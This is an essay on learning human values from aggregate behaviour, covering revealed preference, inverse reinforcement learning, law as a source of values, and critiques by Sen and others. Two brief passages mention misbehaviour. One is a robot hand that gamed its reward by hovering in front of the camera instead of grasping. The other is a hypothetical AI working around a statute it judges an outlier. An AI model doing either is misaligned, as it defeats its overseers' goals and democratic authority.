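# Learning humanity's values from aggregate behaviour: what inconsistent regulation and the critique of revealed preference imply for AI

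## What it means to infer a society's values from its behaviour

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value from data, so that nobody has to write those values down. In most research, a system observes how one person drives, shops or chooses between two answers, and estimates what that person wants. A more ambitious version would infer a whole society's values from the rules it passes, the money its members spend and the habits they keep. Economists have made similar inferences about governments since at least the 1960s.

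Suppose a government adopts a safety rule that costs $100 million and saves 10 lives. The rule costs $10 million per life saved, so the government apparently values a life at $10 million or more. The $10 million figure is the rule's implied valuation, the value of a life at which the rule becomes worth its cost. It is only a minimum, because a government that valued a life at $50 million would adopt the same rule. When a government accepts a danger to save money, the implied valuation is a maximum instead.

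Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, worked out floors of this kind for the US Air Force in a 1963 dissertation. An Air Force manual advised pilots when to eject from an aircraft with failing controls and when to try to land it. Following the advice would save some pilots but lose more aircraft, which implied that a pilot's life was worth at least $270,000, as Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014) recounts. Carlson's other case, an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, gave a floor between $1.17 million and $9.0 million. The two results are consistent because both are floors. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) estimates a ceiling from US states that adopted a 65-mph limit, where drivers saved time but more of them died. With time priced at the average hourly wage, the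 states gained about $1.54 million (in 1997 dollars) for each extra death, so they presumably valued a life at no more than that.

All of these inferences depend on what the officials knew, what else they could have done, and why they acted. If the officials behind the $100 million rule expected it to save 50 lives, the floor on how much they valued a life was $2 million, however many lives the rule went on to save. If they expected it to save 10 lives, but a milder rule would have saved 8 of them for $40 million, then the stricter rule spent another $60 million to save the last 2, and the floor rises to $30 million. And if a statute left the officials no choice, we can't infer anything from the rule's adoption about how they value a life.

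Purpose is the hardest of the three to check. ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for the body that advises US agencies on procedure, warned that an implied value of life may be a by-product of decisions that officials made for other reasons. Carlson had noticed the same problem. Some of the money for the ejection capsule may have been spent on morale, to show air crews that the service cared about them, and many of the generals who approved such spending had been pilots themselves.

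A dispute from January 2026 also concerns purpose. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the lives that its clean air rules save from fine particles and ozone, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. The New York Times took this to mean that the agency now valued a life at zero dollars. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency said that the old figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, and that it would leave them out while it considered other techniques. An agency might omit such figures because it doesn't value lives or because it distrusts its estimates, so the omission alone doesn't show which is true.

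The official "value of a statistical life" in US regulation is based on how individuals value small risks to themselves, not on past government decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example: if 100,000 people would each pay $50 on average to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million, at which the rule above passes easily, with benefits of $142 million. Most such estimates are based on private choices, above all the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs. Rules that apply the official figure therefore partly reflect the same wage data, and a learner that treated rules and wages as independent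 evidence would count some of it twice.

### Revealed preference and its consistency condition

These calculations use a general method called revealed preference, which means inferring people's preferences from their choices. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 for consumers. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) applies the method to shopping records and uses the usual definition. A shopper who buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more directly reveals a preference for A over B. If p is the prices on the day, the condition is p·B ≤ p·A.

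A preference can explain many choices only if it is consistent across them. Suppose bread costs $2 and milk $1, and a shopper spends $9 on four loaves and one pint. One loaf and four pints would have cost her $6, so she reveals a strict preference for the basket with more bread. The next week the prices swap, and she spends $9 on one loaf and four pints, although the first week's basket would have cost $6. Her choices rank each basket strictly above the other, so no stable ranking fits both weeks.

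The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such loops, however many baskets they involve. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that satisfying the axiom is sufficient for purchases to be consistent with utility maximisation. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) states that purchases are consistent with maximising a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if they contain no revealed-preference cycle with a strict step.

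Laws don't come with shelf prices, but there is a version for choices from any menu of options. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Supplement to Preferences*, state it as the strong axiom: if someone chooses X when Y is available, and elsewhere chooses Y when Z is available, they may never choose Z and leave X when both are on offer. They add that researchers need it because they never get to see a person choose from every possible menu. For regulators the analogue is simple. A government that adopts one rule at $10 million a life and turns down another at $2 million has set its floor above its ceiling, and no single valuation fits, at least if the two rules differ in nothing but cost and lives. (Real regulators have paid very different amounts per life saved.)

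Afriat's theorem shows that a person's consistent choices can be described as maximising something. It doesn't show whether that something is what the person cares about.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning counterpart of revealed preference. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, the machine is given the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal, or nearly so.

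*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a standard set-up: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a starting state, and the probabilities for which state follows each action. The reward function is not given. A person follows a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state. The learner observes the person's behaviour, proposes candidate reward functions, works out how someone with each of them would behave, and keeps the candidates that match its observations.

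Early methods, from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's paper of 2000 onwards, looked for the reward under which the observed policy beat its rivals by the widest margin. People make mistakes, though, and most later work allows for them with a noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, R(a) is that action's reward, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. When actions have long-run consequences, their total expected value replaces R. Better actions are more likely, but bad ones remain possible. β is the assumed degree of rationality. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit they always take the best option, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains.

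To apply the formula to the safety rule, let v be the government's valuation of a life in millions of dollars. Adopting the rule then has a reward of 10v − 100, and rejecting it has a reward of zero. If β is 0.05, a government with v = 14.2 adopts the rule 89% of the time and one with v = 5 about 8% of the time, so observing adoption favours the higher valuation by roughly twelve to one. If β is 0.01, it favours the higher valuation by only 1.6 to one. If β is very large, adoption rules out every v below 10 and none above it, which gives the economists' floor. The back-of-envelope division is therefore IRL under the assumption that the government makes no mistakes.

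The designer usually sets β by hand, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods still require this. One reason is that doubling every reward and halving β gives exactly the same behaviour in the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β takes a calibration task in which the researcher already knows the reward. It is hard to think of such a task for a society.

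This may matter less than it seems, at least with plenty of data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner with the wrong β still ranks all possible policies correctly. The same theorem also shows that this guarantee covers no other mistake in the model of how people choose.

### Which data, and whose values

A population's behaviour comes in roughly three kinds. The first is what governments decide through laws and budgets, such as the speed limits above. The second is market behaviour, including what people buy and what pay they accept. The third is everyday and online conduct, such as how people travel, what they eat and what they click on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives Spotify as a case where learning from a population already works, since it predicts which unfamiliar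 bands a listener will like from other listeners' habits.

De Font-Reaulx also points out that any such record is incomplete, because people care about many things they have never had occasion to act on. He would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but nothing he has done so far would show it. For a society, the missing cases include new technologies and unprecedented catastrophes, where the stakes are probably highest. He thinks a learner could fill much of the gap by reasoning from values it has already learned, such as inferring from people's wish to stay healthy that they don't want scorpions in their bedrooms. But that requires a model of why people want things, which a bare reward function leaves out.

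Spotify uses the behaviour of many listeners to guess what one listener wants. A learner could instead infer one set of values for the whole population, which is a different task even with identical data. If 60% of a city's residents want bars to close at eleven and 40% want them open until three, a learner that targets individuals stores both wishes, but one that targets the population has to produce a single answer. For that it needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns everybody's well-being into a single score. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that much existing work models society as a whole and overlooks the differing preferences within it. Its method gives each value its own component in the reward, so that a system can represent groups who weigh the same values differently.

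### Behaviour as a joint product

Values are only one of the things that produce behaviour. For a society one can write

conduct = F(values, beliefs, constraints, influence, error)

where the constraints include income and law, and influence is how much each person's wishes count towards the outcome. Go back to the $100 million rule. Perhaps the public puts a high value on life. Perhaps officials overestimated the danger, or a court ordered them to act. The firm that makes the safety equipment may have lobbied for the rule, or ministers may have panicked after an accident they would have judged differently a year later. Each story ends with the same rule on the books.

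Armstrong and Mindermann group everything besides values that shapes behaviour into a "planner", the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. They prove that behaviour alone is not enough to tell the planner and the reward function apart. A standard IRL learner assumes a planner, the noisy-choice formula, rather than learning one. It therefore attributes every regularity in behaviour to values and every irregularity to noise.

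Random errors do little harm because they average out over many observations, but systematic errors remain. If officials always expect rules to save twice as many lives as they do, a learner that assumes their beliefs are accurate will infer twice their real valuation of a life, and more data will only make it more confident. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person who can see only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond his view. The learner assumes he is a noisy but far-sighted planner, so it concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Across the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality did far more damage to the inferences than the irrationality itself.

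How bad this gets in general is debatable. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that the noisy-choice learner is not robust to any error, however slight, about how people discount the future or how actions lead to outcomes. But robustness here is a strict mathematical guarantee, and a method that lacks it can still do tolerably in practice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* found that a noisy-choice model with a fitted β approximates many known biases well enough to improve the inference. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that assuming people choose noisily is much safer than assuming they choose perfectly. None of this work was about legislatures or markets, where beliefs, income and influence all skew the record of behaviour at once. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) seems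 right that noise cannot represent all the ways people fall short of the best choice.

Other data can sometimes separate the factors. De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper, Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Already knowing that he hates anchovies helps us tell which. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) separates beliefs from preferences in language models by eliciting a model's beliefs as well as recording its choices. Even this may not fully separate them in people, because people's beliefs also shape what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that students changed their preferences about education once researchers corrected their mistaken theories of how learning works.

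Three distortions matter most for population data, and each affects one kind of data most. Political power distorts laws and budgets, because organised groups and vote-seeking politicians pull policy away from what the public values. Purchasing power distorts market spending, because a rich person who mildly wants something can outbid a poor person who urgently needs it. Akrasia, or weakness of will, means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. It most distorts data on everyday and online behaviour, such as scrolling that people later regret.

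### How present AI systems get values from people

Today's language models acquire human values in other ways. They first learn to predict text, and in doing so learn a good deal about human attitudes. Developers then ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt, and train the model towards the kind they prefer. This training also uses the noisy-choice formula, normally with β set to 1. Increasingly, a second AI model makes these comparisons. Some developers also write down principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said in influential published work that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

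*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% started from principles. Papers that gave the number of human raters usually had fewer than 100. Most papers looked for values in individual interactions rather than in what communities or states already practise, though this finding is tentative because the review's annotators agreed on that question only about 61% of the time. Learning values from the behaviour of a whole society remains mostly a proposal. The closest thing in daily use is the recommender system, which learns from what millions of people play and click in order to predict, for example, which song a listener will want next.

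## The case for learning values from law, policy and conduct

The simplest design for a learner of this kind uses behaviour as its main evidence and treats it as reliable by default. Its supporters usually start by arguing that behaviour shows what people will give up for the things they value. Anyone can tell a survey that they care about clean air without giving anything up. A household that pays the same rent for a smaller flat, further from the main road, has given something up for clean air, and an economist can estimate how much.

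Behaviour also covers far more situations than a questionnaire could. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of US health officials, who made thousands of decisions about schools, restaurants, gyms and masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each decision helped some people at the expense of others, and nobody could have written survey questions about all of them in advance.

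Another advantage of laws and official policies is that they come from procedures most people accept. Elected representatives vote on a statute, courts test it, and the losing side mostly complies.

No single kind of data has all these advantages, though. The household pays for its own flat, but a legislator who votes for a clean-air rule mostly spends other people's money, so the vote is weaker evidence of the legislator's values than it looks. Legislators can lose their seats over unpopular votes, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Market choices cost the chooser money, but nobody voted to give the pattern of rents any authority. A defender of this view therefore needs one argument for law and another for private conduct.

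### Law as a record of values

Nay (2023) makes the argument for law in *Law Informs Code*. He begins with the familiar problem in AI that nobody can write down how desirable every action would be in every situation. Developers always leave something out, and a system may then do well on what they wrote at the expense of what they forgot. In one of his examples, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the same reward.

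Legislators and contract lawyers can't foresee every case either. They handle this partly with standards, which are open-ended requirements such as "reasonable care" that courts apply to new facts. A system trained on both statutes and court decisions would therefore see general aims along with many examples of courts applying them. Nay hopes that it could learn to extend those aims to cases that no legislator considered.

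Nay next considers whose values a system should learn. AI developers are remote from the billions of people their systems affect, and it is unclear who gave them the right to choose an ethics for everybody else. Public law, which includes constitutional, criminal and administrative law, at least has democratic origins. Courts can also settle disputes about what it means, and where no court has ruled, legal experts can give an opinion. Nay thinks that surveys, and collections of situations that people have labelled as ethical or unethical, have no comparable authority for turning many opinions into one verdict.

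He concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power and that it aggregates citizens' preferences imperfectly. But he claims that law, "if properly parsed", is the most legitimate record of a society's values that a computer could use. His claim depends heavily on that qualification, because parsing the law properly would include telling a public value from the result of a successful lobbying campaign.

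In an experiment that Nay cites, 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When the programs were run on the same driving data, they issued noticeably different numbers and types of tickets. Nay takes this as evidence that even narrow rules are hard to turn into code, which is a reason to learn from how officials and courts apply the law as well as from its text. But if competent people can't agree on what a speed limit requires, they will probably disagree more about which values lie behind it.

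### Obeying the law and learning from it

A system could also obey the law. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, whom Nay quotes, uses the term "law-following AI" for a system that rigorously complies with a defined set of human rules, interpreted as if they applied to it as they would to a person. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, wants more than compliance. He says most writers have cast law as an umpire that penalises bad behaviour and have neglected its potential as a coach that provides good examples to imitate.

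Boeglin's running example is an AI assistant asked to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500. Current US law doesn't treat an AI system as a legal agent, so the assistant owes its user none of the duties that a human agent would. Boeglin thinks it should learn from those duties anyway. For instance, it should not pick a worse room because it earns the developer a higher commission.

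Obeying the law differs most from acting on values inferred from it when one law conflicts with the rest. Suppose an AI infers from hundreds of safety rules that a society values a life at about $10 million, and then encounters a statute that implies $2 million. A system that obeys the law will follow the statute, but one that acts on its inferred values might treat the statute as an outlier and work around it. That would forfeit the democratic authority that made law an attractive source of values. The safest approach is probably to obey the law where it applies and use inferred values only where it leaves a choice.

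Law leaves many choices open. It covers what people must not do more than what they should do, and a system that treated legal permission as approval would go badly wrong. As Boeglin notes, hate speech is generally legal in the United States, though many people see no value in it. He suggests that a system could fill such gaps by finding the principle behind a rule and applying it beyond the rule's literal limits, by falling back on some other ethical theory, or by asking a person to decide. The gaps don't worry him much, because he expects most AI systems to act on behalf of a particular person or company. That is a reasonable answer for a hotel-booking assistant, but it doesn't help a system that is supposed to learn the values of a whole society, since there is no single person to ask.

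Boeglin also replies to the objection that law is too inconsistent to learn from. He says that inconsistency often makes it harder to identify the law's general purposes than to work out what it requires in a specific case. That seems right, and it helps if an assistant is meant to act as a careful lawyer would advise. But a value learner has to identify those general purposes. Boeglin accepts that the objection is stronger against the idea that law contains underlying moral principles, though he doesn't think it defeats even that idea.

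Public spending raises a similar difficulty. Boeglin suggests that an AI system could use the economists' method of implied valuation here too, inferring from what governments fund that society generally values childhood education above adult education, and local sports teams above graffiti collectives. The first conclusion sounds plausible. The second might also be true, but a team's owner can threaten to move the team to another city, and a graffiti collective has no such leverage. The budget would look the same whether the funding reflected society's values or the owner's leverage.

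Law-first writers need not trust conduct in general. In the law of agency, an agent normally can't set aside a client's clear instructions just because the client's past behaviour suggests that the client wants something else. Boeglin argues that AI should likewise prioritise what users ask for, in context, over their supposed revealed preferences. He thinks past behaviour is still useful evidence, but criticises social media algorithms that treat whatever holds a user's attention as what the user wants. So a learner that took law seriously as a guide would have reason not to rely too heavily on clicks.

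Another objection to every proposal in this family is that a system can understand what people value and still not act on it, much as a fraudster may know the law of fraud better than his victims do. Learning from law could at most settle what the system should aim for, and developers would still have to make it pursue that aim.

### Learning a government's idea of fairness

Nay and Boeglin both work with legal texts. Pardeshi and colleagues start from decisions and ask what idea of fairness would explain them. They assume that a policymaker judges each option by how well off it leaves every individual, and combines those individual scores, or utilities, with a weighted power mean:

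M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p)

Here d is the number of people, u₁ is the first person's utility, and w₁ is the weight the policymaker gives to that person. The weights sum to one. The exponent p measures how the policymaker trades total benefit against equality, and the worst-off person matters more when p is lower. The functions in this family are the only ones that satisfy a short list of conditions. One condition is that the ranking of options shouldn't depend on the units of utility.

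Suppose officials must decide whether to close schools during an epidemic, and the decision affects only two people, a pupil and a frail grandparent. Keeping schools open gives the pupil a utility of 9 and the grandparent 1. Closing them gives each a utility of 4. If both people have equal weight, the scores are as follows.

| Exponent p | What the function measures | Schools open (9 and 1) | Schools closed (4 and 4) |
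|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average utility (utilitarian) | 5 | 4 |
| Near 0 | The square root of the two utilities multiplied together (Nash welfare) | 3 | 4 |
| Minus infinity | The utility of the worst-off person (egalitarian) | 1 | 4 |

A utilitarian keeps the schools open, and the other two close them. The verdict changes at p = 0.5, where both options score 4, so officials who close the schools show that their p is below 0.5. If the same officials would keep schools open when closing them gave each person only 3, their p must be above 0. Each decision rules out some values of p, much as each safety rule sets a lower or upper limit on the value of a life.

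This works only if the weights are known. If they aren't, the decision to close also fits a utilitarian who gives the pupil a weight below 0.375, so one decision can't distinguish officials who care about equality from officials who care less about pupils. Decisions in which the pupil is the worse-off person would help tell them apart. Economists have estimated such weights from real policy, notably Mexico's PROGRESA programme of payments to poor families.

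Pardeshi and colleagues study two learning tasks. In the first, the learner sees the utility each option gives to each person and the policymaker's numerical score for that option. In the second, which is closer to real life, it sees only pairs of options and which of the two the policymaker preferred. The paper proves that the number of examples needed for either task grows no faster than a fixed power of d, the number of people. If the weights are known, the number of examples doesn't depend on d in the first task and grows with the logarithm of d in the second. If the weights are unknown, it grows in proportion to d log d in both tasks.

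This is very encouraging for a committee deciding on behalf of 18 people. But for a country of 100 million with unknown weights, d log d is more than two billion comparisons, before any constant factors, and no government has made that many decisions. The paper says that running the algorithm nationally could be prohibitively expensive. A practical learner would have to sort people into groups, such as regions or income bands, and somebody would have to choose the groups.

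The guarantees also hold when the comparisons are noisy. In one version, each recorded comparison is independently reversed with probability ρ, and the number of examples needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². If 10% of comparisons are wrong, the learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples, and if 40% are wrong, 25 times as many. The other version uses the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, in which mistakes are more likely when two options are nearly as good as each other. Here the learner can estimate the amount of noise along with p and the weights, because the power mean has a fixed scale and so a change in the noise can't be mistaken for a doubling of the rewards.

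So far the evidence comes mostly from proofs. The paper's experiments used realistic utilities for 18 people connected with a food-donation charity, but the researchers chose the "true" p and weights and simulated the judgements. The algorithm recovered the weights better as the data grew and the noise fell. In the pairwise task, its estimates of p varied more when the true p was negative, which is the range that represents policymakers who care most about the worst off. The researchers suspect that changing p affects the fit less in that range.

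"Noise" in these results means errors that scatter, so the guarantees don't cover officials who always err in the same direction. In the school closures example, suppose the officials' true p is 0.25. They close schools because they believe this will raise the grandparent's utility to 4, but it rises only to 2. A learner with accurate utilities would record that they chose 4 and 2 over 9 and 1. Under equal weights, that choice makes sense only if p is below about −0.1, so the learner would overestimate how much the officials care about the worst off. The false value fits the data perfectly, and more closures ordered under the same belief won't correct it. Consistent lobbying would have the same effect. If officials always gave way to one group, the learner would assign that group a high weight, and nothing in the data would show that the public disagreed.

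The paper explicitly rules this out by assuming that officials act in the public interest and approximately maximise some social welfare function. It also lists a problem for future work, which is that someone has to estimate the utilities and may get them wrong. The theorems show that values can be learned from past decisions if values, plus scatter, produced those decisions.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on the world's roads

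The strongest practical evidence for learning from conduct comes from navigation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used IRL to learn which routes travellers prefer. Drivers trade off time, distance, hills, safety, scenery and much else, but hardly anyone could say at what rate. The model represented the world's road network with about 200 million states and was trained on 110 million trips. The reward for each stretch of road depended on features such as predicted travel time, surface and speed limit, plus a separate adjustable number for that stretch. The full model had 360 million parameters. The paper describes the work as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

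The researchers tested whether the model's preferred route exactly matched the one the traveller took. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%. IRL raised it to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16% over the hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested in a smaller set of cities, the gain was about 24%.

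This shows that IRL can handle data from a very large population and improve a product that people use every day. It also generalises to some extent, since the same learned rewards work for any destination. It is less clear whether the model has learned what drivers value.

In one of the paper's examples, a map of Nottingham wrongly marked a stretch of road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Local drivers used the road, so the model learned to give that stretch a large positive reward. This was the right correction for predicting routes, but it misdescribes the drivers' values, because they had no special liking for that stretch. They knew the road was open, and the model could represent that knowledge only as reward. A learner that did this with laws might infer that a society values a regulation for its own sake when its officials merely had better information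 about the danger.

Another complication is that Barnes and colleagues used trips made with navigation switched on, so many drivers were presumably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. To that extent, their behaviour reflects the previous version of the software as well as their own preferences. Similarly, if AI systems came to draft much of the law, a later system that studied the statutes would partly be learning from earlier AI systems.

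The researchers also had to decide which behaviour to count. They removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, although some people drive in loops for pleasure. They acknowledge that, even after this filtering, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences. The data also cover only the people in the vehicles. If drivers like a short cut through a quiet street, the model will learn to rate it highly, even if the residents object.

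Matching past routes tests only whether a model can predict behaviour. People endorse the inferred values if they accept them as a guide to what should happen, once they understand them and their consequences. A model may correctly predict that a driver will speed on an empty road at night, but it doesn't follow that he wants his self-driving car to speed, still less that his neighbours do. In route-finding the gap between prediction and endorsement is usually small, because a driver can easily ignore a suggestion he dislikes. If an AI system inferred the wrong values from a century of legislation, society would find the error much harder to notice and reverse.

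Boeglin proposes applying IRL to judges because of this problem with ordinary conduct. People often act unethically, so watching them won't reveal what is ethical. Watching judges may reveal what is legal, especially on the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes's controversial view that law consists only of predictions of what courts will do. If Holmes was right, a system that predicts judges perfectly has learned all of the law. But the same doesn't hold for values. A perfect model of the judges who once enforced racial segregation would have captured the law of their time, and no one should want an AI system to adopt what those judges upheld.

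### The biases of the alternatives

Defenders of learning from behaviour reasonably reply that a system has to get its values from somewhere and every other source is biased too. Survey answers depend on how the questions are worded and who agrees to take part. Developers choose the few people who are paid to rate AI answers. A list of principles reflects whoever wrote it, and standards negotiated between groups depend on who was invited. Boeglin similarly argues that some set of norms must guide AI, and that almost any alternative to law has serious problems of workability and legitimacy. He adds that if the law is unjust, the remedy is to reform it for everyone rather than hold AI to separate rules.

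Bias in law is also easier for outsiders to detect than bias in a company's private instructions to its raters or in a developer's unexamined sense of what a decent answer looks like, which strengthens the argument. In a democracy, the text of a statute is public, and so, usually, are the votes for and against it. Journalists can often find out who lobbied for it, and historians can compare it with what other countries did. A known bias of moderate size may be safer than an unknown one, because people can argue about it and try to correct for it.

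This is a good reason to include law and conduct in the evidence, and perhaps to give law the most weight on questions a legislature has debated. It is a weaker reason to trust either without correction. A visible bias is better than a hidden one because someone can remove it, but a learner that copies the record as it stands keeps the bias.

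## The case for correcting behaviour before learning from it

On a more cautious view than the one above, behaviour is good evidence of values once the learner has modelled what distorts it, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is still useful to someone who knows about the error. The learner might correct for lobbying when learning from laws, for income when learning from market spending, and for people's tendency to overweight the present when learning from late-night scrolling. But even one person's choices need interpreting, for reasons that the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman set out.

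### What a choice leaves out

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) complained that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

Suppose two people each give $100 to a campaign against torture. One is sickened by the thought of torture and feels better when it stops. Sen calls this sympathy, and Peacock (2019) explains in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that it depends on her being aware of how others are doing. The other donor isn't distressed by torture but gives because he thinks it is wrong, which Sen calls commitment. The donations look identical in the data. Yet an AI system that aimed only to improve the donors' welfare could help the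 sympathetic donor by keeping news of torture from her, which would do nothing for the committed donor, who wants the torture to stop.

So a designer has to decide whether the system should learn about people's welfare or their values in the ordinary sense. The committed donor's gift is probably some of the best evidence of her values, but it is misleading about her welfare because it may leave her worse off.

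Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that revealed preference is an unclear concept and that economists should abandon it. His central point is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. A learner that concluded she likes wasabi would predict her next meal badly. Consumer theory usually avoids the problem by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying. That assumption may be tolerable for bread and milk, but it is a poor one for a government regulating a new chemical.

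Some economists and philosophers reply that a preference, at least in economics, is just a pattern in someone's choices. This definition avoids a risky inference from behaviour to mental states. Beck answers that avoiding the inference achieves little if the resulting "preferences" don't support predictions about new situations, and such predictions often depend on what people believe. This problem is especially serious for an AI that learns values from behaviour, since its designers want it to act in situations that nobody has yet faced.

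Modelling a mistake can also turn puzzling behaviour into good evidence of what someone wants. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row, and a gambler turns down a bet that pays $10 on heads for one that pays $9 on tails. Taken at face value, her choice suggests that she is giving up money for the pleasure of betting on tails. In *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences*, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin discuss this kind of gambler and find it much more plausible that she thinks tails is "due". Once the model includes that false belief, we can infer from her bets that she wants money. But Kőszegi and Rabin have to assume that she doesn't care about coin flips for their own sake, which is very reasonable but can't be established from her bets alone.

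### Ranking options without guessing at motives

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid such guesses by defining welfare in terms of choice itself. A choice counts because the person made it, whether or not it reflects a deeper objective. The difficulty is that people often choose differently when nothing important seems to have changed.

Bernheim and Rangel's solution is to describe each decision as a set of options plus an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect what the person picks but that a policymaker should ignore when judging the result. Examples include which option a form preselects, how a leaflet words the information and when the person decides. They suggest distinguishing ancillary conditions from features of the options by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision on the person's behalf. A car's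 colour stays the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the option, while a preselected box on the buyer's form affects only the act of choosing, so it is ancillary.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule is that x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. This rule can't produce a circular ranking. Suppose it ranked tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa, and cocoa above tea. A person offered all three has to pick one. If she picks tea, she has chosen it when cocoa was available, so cocoa can't be better than tea. The same argument works for the other two drinks. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling one of the person's choices.

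Under ordinary revealed preference, the shopper whose purchases of bread and milk formed a loop had no stable ranking. This rule leaves her two baskets unranked, and the loop doesn't affect what can be inferred from her other choices.

However, the rule often leaves options unranked. A single exception overturns a ranking, so including more situations can only remove rankings. Bernheim and Rangel accept that including every conceivable situation might reveal so many inconsistencies that choice becomes almost useless as a guide. This is a problem for a learner with data on a whole population, because the noisy-choice formula implies that, with enough observations, a person will choose every available option at least once.

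### Deciding which choices to discard

Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst "prune" the data by discarding suspect choices and applying the rule to the rest. Suppose a homeowner can buy full flood cover or a cheaper basic policy. He picks basic cover when a leaflet puts the risk of flooding at 1% a year, but full cover when it puts the risk at 26% over the 30 years of his mortgage. The two figures describe the same risk, because a house with a 99% chance of staying dry each year has about a 74% chance of staying dry for 30 years. He has chosen each policy when the other was available, so the rule can't rank them.

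Suppose a quiz shows that he took "1% a year" to mean that his house would be safe for the next 99 years. The analyst discards the choice he based on that misunderstanding. Only his choice of full cover remains, so the analyst concludes that full cover is better. If the quiz had instead shown that he took 26% to be the risk in a single year, the analyst would have discarded the choice of full cover and concluded that basic cover is better. His choices are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the quiz result and on the analyst's judgement that this sort of misunderstanding disqualifies a choice.

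The case is harder if he understood both leaflets and the 30-year figure frightened him. The fear may have clouded his judgement, or it may have made him take a real danger seriously for once. Asking him which leaflet he would rather decide by doesn't settle this because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, his answer is another choice. If somebody questions its authority, he would need to make a further choice about that one, and so on without end. Counting choices doesn't settle it either, since someone might make most of their choices in poor conditions. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't resolve a similar dispute over whether people judge a temptation better in advance or when it is in front of them.

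Their most developed grounds for pruning are narrow and require evidence, from psychology, neuroscience or a simple test of knowledge, that the person misperceived the options. For instance, American visitors to Britain are sometimes injured because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know the traffic comes from the right. No sensible observer infers that they wanted to be hit. On this account, the mistake lies in how a person perceives the options, not in what he chooses given that perception.

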